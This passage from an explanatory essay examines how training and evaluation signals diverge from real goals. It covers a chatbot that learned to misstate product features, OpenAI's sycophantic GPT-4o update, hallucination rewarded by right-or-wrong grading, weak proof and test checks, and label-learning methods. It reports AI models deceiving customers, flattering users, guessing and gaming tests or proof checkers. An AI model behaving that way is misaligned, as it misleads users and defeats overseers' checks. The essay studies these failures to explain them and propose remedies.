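A larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations to produce training labels. In one version, it judged them right after deciding what to buy. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight, it first learned how the purchase had turned out.

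Training the chatbot on immediate judgements raised customers' satisfaction, but the value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training it on judgements made in hindsight raised both satisfaction and value.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to try chatbots trained in these two ways.

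| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots. Both had learned from comparisons, so they differed because of when the judge compared the conversations and what it knew by then. Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate judgement depends on what customers expect, which the chatbot can change by exaggerating. Exaggerating can't change facts about the product, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. Simulating the result, even inaccurately, removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot said.

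Results were unusually easy to simulate in the shopping task because the researchers had a complete table of product features. In the human study, participants who decided not to buy received no new information, so their feedback can't show whether a chatbot talked them out of a good purchase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

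OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it. That user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose the reward's faults.

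By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to consider an optional early testing phase. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

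Each thumbs rating judges a single reply rather than comparing replies, but it usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues expect that arrangement to make sycophancy worse. The OpenAI episode fits their conjecture but is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs ratings. OpenAI said only that user feedback likely amplified the shift.

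Thumbs ratings may still be useful despite the episode. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both could be right, because a thumbs-down can point to a real failure, while a thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone, whether or not it helped.

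### Errors from simulated users and delayed results

Most of the experiments above used language models to simulate users, and these simulated users are easier to serve than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as a simulated user, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulated users also volunteered more details and showed less frustration. A customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

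An assistant can also adapt to the simulated user it trains with. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with different simulators and found that what the assistants learned did not fully carry over to conversations with people. It also did not fully carry over to simulators they hadn't trained with, so developers could use unfamiliar simulators as a cheap first check.

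These errors don't all skew the results in the same direction. Laban and colleagues think their simulation underestimates how often models get lost, because real users misunderstand things, give up and may never supply all the details. But few real users reveal exactly one detail per message, which may make the simulation harder than a real conversation. When the researchers varied the number of pieces in a test on two models, splitting an instruction into two was enough to cause the problem.

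Testing on real conversations avoids the need for simulated users but makes fair comparisons harder. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, but the follow-up questions may have been harder.

Real outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose good advice works 70% of the time and worse advice 50% of the time. If annotators see one result of each, the good advice does better in 35% of cases, worse in 15%, and equally well in the other half. If they choose at random when the results are equal, they prefer the good advice in only 60% of comparisons. More labels can correct for this noise, but not for missing results, such as those of users who followed bad advice and never came back to report the result.

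## What happens when only the final result is checked?

Results in the real world arrive late and depend on luck, so developers like tasks where a program can check the result immediately. A script can compare an answer with a reference, a proof checker can examine a formal proof, and a test suite can run code. Fatigue and flattery don't affect these checks. But a person who asks a factual question also wants to know how far to trust the answer, and a person who asks for a bug fix wants code that the project can keep. The checks usually don't cover either of these needs.

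### Producing a statement and judging one

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the problem first to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text and nobody grades its answers. They compare producing a valid statement with the narrower task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

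Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Then build a true-or-false test in which half the items come from the training text, assumed to contain no errors, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. Count its verdict as "valid" when that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If the model misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ of the items, the rate at which it produces errors when it writes is at least

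$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

Since each half of the test counts equally, $2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of training text below it.

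- Every error above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|E|$. If 10% of all errors are above it, the model writes one of them at least 10% of the time.
- The share of training text below the threshold exceeds the model's own probability of writing something below it by at most $\delta$. Whatever the model writes there is either an error or a valid statement, and the valid ones add up to at most $|V|/|E|$.

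Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a name to a date. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If a model with $\delta = 0$ misjudges 30% of the items on a test of whether such answers are valid, it must give a wrong date at least 59% of the time when asked for a birthday. In this sense, producing answers is at least as hard as judging them, which supports the usual reason for asking annotators to judge.

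Kalai and colleagues also estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a few small terms. One of these depends on the number of training examples and is about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million examples.

A finished product can avoid these errors. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. It would be poorly calibrated to the training text, but later training doesn't have to preserve that calibration. Pretraining therefore explains how the falsehoods arise, but not why they remain after later training.

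### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues conclude that declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because a guess still scores better whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

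"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a scale from 1 to 10, and a reply that admits ignorance may still score lower than a fair one that contains a falsehood.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Choose a confidence level $t$, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to earn

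$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the expected score from answering at four levels of confidence.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | 40% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
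| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the third row, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

Some school and university entrance exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues say the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise no single model can be best for graders who weigh errors differently. They also say the penalties should be added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the well-known benchmarks reward guessing.

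According to the paper, developers favour the models and methods that score well on tests, so models that guess get ahead. Its main text reports no training experiment, but training with verifiable rewards uses the same marking scheme, so the same arithmetic applies. Whether a model learns to guess also depends on which answers it samples during training. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, a guess gets the same reward as "I don't know", so the reward favours neither. The reward favours guessing on questions where guesses sometimes succeed, and the habit can then spread to questions where they don't.

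### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward itself. Their model gives an answer together with a number $q$, its stated probability of being right. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence gets −0.01.

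It might seem that a model could play safe by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a stated confidence of zero. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the model expects

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big]$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ is largest for the answer most likely to be right, the reward encourages the model to give that answer and report its confidence accurately. Not every forecast penalty has this effect. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer that is 50% likely to be right earns −0.19 on average even when the model reports 50% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

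Damani and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
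|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures for the right-or-wrong reward are consistent with a model that claims to be certain of nearly everything. On every dataset, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers (0.37 on HotpotQA), and its stated confidence was no higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration error fell on HotpotQA during this training, but only because the model got more questions right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration became worse.

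The comparison is slightly unfair to the right-or-wrong reward, because training with that reward didn't require the model to state its confidence. A second model trained to judge the first one's answers recovers most of the benefit, but this requires running two models. The Brier term still did better on unfamiliar questions, but an average error of 21 percentage points is large for anyone deciding whether to trust an answer. The model also still answers every question, so someone has to choose a confidence threshold and replace answers below it with "I don't know".

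In mathematics, the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A version first trained on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell sharply.

Two papers build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning to the confidence it states at the end. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) still trains a model to state its uncertainty, but replaces the right-or-wrong label with a graded target based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. One correct answer is weak evidence of whether the model would be right nine times out of ten or only five, so a graded target could in principle teach more per question.

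### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics and measures how often they guess when they don't know. To get this rate, it takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The two GPT rates come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the other three from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

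| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A high guessing rate doesn't always mean more false statements. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 50% of the other 40. It makes 20 false statements. A model that knows only 30 of the answers and guesses on 30% of the rest makes 21. The rate also doesn't count answers that a cautious model knew but withheld.

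Even so, the spread from 4% to 59% among leading models means that a model can know a lot without guessing often. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on this test in October. We can't tell from these figures which training reward produced the difference, because the developers also used different data and methods, but the figures are consistent with the idea that scoring rules matter. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the company's overall index partly to fewer hallucinations, so declining to answer rather than guessing can now raise a model's place in a ranking that developers quote in their announcements.

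Diagnosing the problem has not solved it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of them at OpenAI, and OpenAI's newest models have the two highest rates in the table.

### From right answers to valid proofs

Mathematics used to be the clearest example of how much a check of the final answer can miss. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs. The same models did very well in competitions with numerical answers, but on the Olympiad proofs expert graders gave the best of them about a quarter of the available marks and all the others less than 5%.

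As with the sum of primes earlier, a correct number doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. A solver may have spotted a pattern in a few small cases and guessed that it continues, which earns almost no marks when the task is to prove it.

Models soon became better at writing proofs. In July 2025 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which awards points for proofs. That was enough for a gold medal. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* described a way to reward the proofs themselves. Its developers first trained a language model to find faults in proofs, then trained a second model to write proofs that the first would accept. They also rewarded the second model for assessing its own proofs honestly. It too reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Models improved in many other ways during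 these months, so the change of reward doesn't explain all of the progress.

Tests with checkable answers no longer distinguish the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), leading specialists in computer-checked mathematics, responded in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both in ordinary prose and in code that a computer can check.

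### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean is the most widely used program for checking proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians rewrite a proof as code, which Lean then verifies, so that nobody has to check every step by hand. Unlike final-answer marking, this rejects any proof with a faulty step. But Lean only verifies the proof of the statement in the code, not whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

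Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Somebody might write it in Lean as the claim that

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \ge 3$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the claim is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. In this case the mistake would be discovered, because nobody could prove the claim.

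A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone codes the theorem as "for every $n \ge 3$ *there are* positive numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$." This is true because all three numbers can be 1, and $1 + 1 \ne 1$. Lean would accept a proof of a line or two, but it would prove nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anyone who knows Lean can spot such a slip in a short statement, but some statements are very long because Lean's standard library doesn't yet define all the objects they mention. According to Xena, a recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Around 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in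 its statement, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked that code carefully.

Xena regards the proof itself as by far the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right, for the same reason as in the first Fermat example. If one of the groups on the list were defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and no proof of it would compile. The proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make a statement easier to prove.

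A formal proof can also be correct but cover less than the paper it comes with. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, about 38 come with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" might assume that the check covered the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, and the gap doesn't suggest that the papers are wrong.

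Checking the final result can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. Xena's writer ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean still saves people from reading 13 million lines of proof. They only have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, which are short for Fermat. Avigad and colleagues support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warn that a rushed effort could do lasting damage. Errors in unread definitions could cause such damage, because later theorems would build on them. In training, a model that writes both the formal statement and the proof can earn the same reward by proving an easier statement, so a person should write the statement or a separate check should verify it.

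### Code that passes the tests but would not be accepted

Programming benchmarks have a similar limit. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard one, consists of 500 problems reported by users of open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code from before the repair, and must write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that everything else still works.

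A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, look for more than passing tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes written by AI models for 95 of these problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

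That figure already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests.

A rejected change may still work. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, others broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem even though every test passed. Style alone is unlikely to explain the gap. METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

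The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments. METR points out that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how good today's models are. They are better evidence about the tests, which gave full marks both to changes that maintainers would accept and to changes they would send back.

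If developers use such tests as a training reward, the reward does not favour the acceptable change. The experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier is an extreme case. Its reward depended on only two simple tests per problem, and the trained model's code became harder to read. Rubrics, which are written criteria for a grader, can cover qualities that tests leave out, such as readability.

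### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also require things that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems.

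In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A model that fixes the problem correctly but uses another name gets an error and no credit. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem came from a change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one.

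The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so its 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the problems that weren't audited.

METR's reviewers seemed to find far fewer wrongful rejections. They looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and judged that the tests had rejected acceptable work on only one problem. But OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular failed change was good enough to accept. A change that fails an unfair test can still be bad. Some of METR's failed changes also came from older models, which fail many problems even when the tests are fair. If wrongful rejections are more common than METR found, the true gap between tests and maintainers is somewhat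 smaller than 24 points.

Overly strict tests also make a high score partly a measure of memory, because the surest way to pass them is to have seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting by that name. OpenAI probed three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions.

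OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

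The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the problems are broken, even a model that solved every sound problem would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. It could pass them because the tests were weak, because it happened to choose the right details, or because it remembered the solutions. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

These flaws arose mainly because benchmark builders reused tests written for a much narrower question, not because of carelessness. OpenAI explains that programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions that the problem description leaves out. The tests did this well, but the benchmark uses them to decide whether any possible change solves the problem.

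All of these errors can occur when a model attempts to solve the problem as intended. A model may also learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Stronger tests make this harder, but if they are also too strict, they reject more genuine solutions.

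## How can the gap be narrowed, and when is the narrower question the better one?

Some remedies suit one kind of task: rewarding honest confidence helps with factual questions, and waiting for the outcome helps with advice. More general methods either bring the question annotators check closer to the one the model must answer, or keep the easier question and train the model only on what the annotators' answers establish.

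### Choosing from a shortlist

People can't weigh a thousand classes for every photograph, but they can choose from a shortlist of five. Tsipras and colleagues used shortlists when they asked people to name the main object in ImageNet pictures.

Conformal prediction is a common way to decide how long each list should be. It runs a classifier on images with known labels and finds the score that, say, 95% of the correct labels reach. For a new image, it lists every class that reaches that score. The list will contain the right label about 95% of the time if the new images resemble the ones used to set the score. In experiments with 450 people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that such lists helped more than fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often.

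*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested shortlists on all thousand ImageNet classes. Each of 600 people labelled 16 pictures, and all could search the full set of classes. People who had only the search tool were right 41% of the time. Accuracy was 63% for people who also saw a classifier's best guess, 64% for those who saw its ten best guesses and 66% for those who saw a conformal prediction set.

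Longer lists of suggested labels helped people less. On hard but undistorted images, people given conformal lists were right 74% of the time when the lists averaged 8 labels and 53% when they averaged about 51. The images with longer lists may also have been harder for people. But when people given ten suggestions chose wrongly on undistorted images, the right label was among the ten 80% of the time.

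Suggesting labels can make people less accurate when the right label is missing. The researchers distorted some images with blur, frost or snow. In one group of ten hard images, the classifier's ten best guesses included the right label only 20% of the time. People who saw these guesses were right 30% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw no guesses. In another group, where the guesses included the right label 60% of the time, seeing them raised accuracy from 24% to 36%.

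Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether annotators should be allowed to choose a label outside the list. Their study had 2,751 people and 16 classes. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could pick "Other" and name a different class. Requiring a choice from the list gave more accurate labels across the useful range of settings, although it guarantees an error whenever the right label is missing from the list.

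A forced choice from a list is right with probability $ca$, where $c$ is the probability that the list contains the right label and $a$ is the probability that people pick that label when it is there. People in this experiment were right 76% of the time without a list. If $a$ is 0.9, the list must contain the right label more than 84% of the time for the forced choice to be more accurate.

When labels will train a model, the pattern of errors matters as well as average accuracy. A classifier tends to leave the same correct class off the lists for similar images, so annotators who must choose from those lists will make similar errors. Models learn recurring errors, as they did with ImageNet's pet ferrets. An "Other" option may lower average accuracy, but it shows the dataset builder where the lists omit the correct class.

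Finding the missing labels takes more work. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) describes a review in which annotators could accept the original label, a suggested one, both or neither. A "neither" answer rules out both labels without identifying what the image contains, and a "both" answer can miss a third valid label. For the test recordings in *FSD50K* (2020), a collection of everyday sounds, annotators reviewed the existing labels and then searched 395 classes for missing ones. Two to five people, including at least one expert, checked each label.

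### Training on what the answer established

If a wider question costs too much, a developer can keep the narrow answer and change the loss. Researchers have developed methods for several kinds of incomplete label:

| Kind of label | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | The right class is one of several | "A cat or a dog" |
| Complementary | One class is wrong | "Not a horse" |
| Positive-unlabelled | Some members of a class, with everything else unchecked | "These 500 pictures show guitars" |

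Complementary labels show how a corrected loss works. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and a model gives probabilities of 0.6 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.1 to "horse". The ordinary loss for class $j$ is $\ell(j) = -\log p(j)$, so the loss for the correct label would be 0.51. But the annotator has told the developer only that the picture doesn't show a dog, or only that it doesn't show a horse.

Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, give a loss for the label "not $k$" when there are $K$ classes:

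$$\bar{\ell}(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell(j) - (K-1)\,\ell(k)$$

With three classes, this means adding the losses of the two remaining classes and subtracting the loss of the excluded one.

- "Not a dog" gives $0.51 + 2.30 - 1.20 = 1.61$.
- "Not a horse" gives $0.51 + 1.20 - 2.30 = -0.59$.

The average is 0.51, the same loss that the label "cat" would have given. This works for any number of classes if each wrong class is equally likely to be the excluded one. Each then has a probability of $1/(K-1)$, so the subtracted term averages to the total loss of all the wrong classes, which leaves only the loss of the right class.

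The proof assumes that the excluded class was picked at random from the incorrect classes. Ishida and colleagues point out that a dataset builder can ensure this by drawing a class at random and asking whether the picture shows it. A search engine proposes classes that seem to fit, which is nearly the opposite of drawing them at random.

Suppose nine out of ten exclusions for cat pictures are "not a dog". The average corrected loss becomes

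$$\ell(\text{cat}) - 0.8\,\ell(\text{dog}) + 0.8\,\ell(\text{horse})$$

Training can now lower the loss by making "dog" less likely and "horse" more likely. Once the model gives "dog" almost no probability, the loss is lowest at 56% for "cat" and 44% for "horse", even though every annotator answered correctly.

*Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Its method lets a dataset builder ask about dogs ten times as often as horses, for example, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the picture. It treats each class as a separate problem, using both the pictures that annotators excluded from the class and the pictures they didn't check for it.

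This is positive-unlabelled learning with the roles reversed. In the usual version, annotators might mark a random quarter of the pictures that contain guitars. A picture with an 80% chance of containing a guitar then has a 20% chance of being marked. A model trained to predict the marks outputs 20%, and dividing by a quarter recovers the 80%. Counting every unmarked picture as "no guitar" would leave the estimate at 20%. The correction fails if annotators mainly mark the obvious guitars.

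Corrected losses can also be hard to train with. The loss of −0.59 above falls without limit as the model's probability for "horse" approaches zero, so a model can lower it by memorizing individual exclusions. When Ishida and colleagues trained a simple model on handwritten digits, the total loss fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data, and test accuracy then declined. They reduced the problem by reversing the training step whenever part of the loss became negative. The resulting models reached 88.1% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 36.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

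Ruling out one class gives less information as the number of classes grows. It leaves two possibilities when there are three classes, but 99 when there are 100. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard methods reach only about 5% to 7% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, even when no label is wrong.

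One remedy is to choose the questions deliberately. Researchers group similar-looking images, give each group a fixed set of four classes, and have a model that reads images and text pick one that doesn't fit each image. Accuracy rises from 6% to 46% on CIFAR-100 and from 4% to 32% on a set with 200 classes. An exclusion now helps identify the right class, because images of one class mostly get the same few exclusions. Methods that use this pattern typically rely on how often each class receives each exclusion, which researchers often estimate from two to five correctly labelled images per class. Some information also comes from the pretrained model used to group the images.

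Partial labels depend on a different assumption, that the right class is always among the candidates. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had ten people label each CIFAR-10 training image and let them select several classes. One person's selection often lacked the right class, though combining all ten selections made this less common. They also compared 27 training methods and found that many simple ones matched or beat complicated ones.

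### The price of hearing only "right" or "wrong"

Sometimes the learner proposes a label and is told only whether it was right, which learning theorists call bandit feedback. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who checks a model's label for each ImageNet picture. A "no" rules out one class but doesn't reveal the right one.

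*Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) describes a crude way to learn from such answers. The learner guesses a random class for each example and keeps only the examples it guessed correctly. With 1,000 classes, it needs about 1,000 examples to get one ordinary label.

A better learner also uses the wrong guesses. Suppose it has a million possible rules for classifying pictures into ten classes, and one of them is always right. It predicts the class given by more of the remaining rules than any other.

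- If it hears the correct class after each mistake, it can discard every rule that voted for another class. At most half the rules survive each mistake, so it makes no more than 19 mistakes.
- If it hears only "wrong", it can discard just the rules that voted for its prediction. These make up at least a tenth of the remaining rules, so it makes no more than 131 mistakes.

In general, the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of about $K$, the number of classes. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013) proves that it never grows by much more. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) extends the result to learners that randomize their predictions.

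The price is lower when no rule is perfect and the aim is to do almost as well as the best one. Erez and colleagues show that over $T$ examples, with a set $H$ of rules, the smallest number of extra mistakes a learner can guarantee is, apart from logarithmic factors, about

$$\min\big\{\,|H| + \sqrt{T},\ \sqrt{KT}\,\big\}$$

If the correct class were revealed each time, the figure would be about $\sqrt{T}$. Withholding it therefore raises the figure by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ when there are very many rules, but makes almost no difference over long runs when there are few. Neural networks can represent an enormous number of rules, so the exception for few rules helps them little.

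These are worst cases for a learner that starts with no information about which rule is best. If a search engine proposes the right class 90% of the time, a yes-or-no check produces a complete label 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward also depends on good proposals. The possible responses far outnumber ImageNet's classes, so training works only if the policy already produces some correct responses.

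### Splitting one judgement into a checklist

"Is this good medical advice?" is much harder to answer consistently than "Does the reply say when to see a doctor?" Developers can write a rubric of narrow questions like the second for each prompt and have a language model check replies against it during training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that yes-or-no checklists make automated evaluation more reliable.

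Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model turn a reference answer for each prompt into 7 to 20 criteria. If $c_j$ is 1 when a reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

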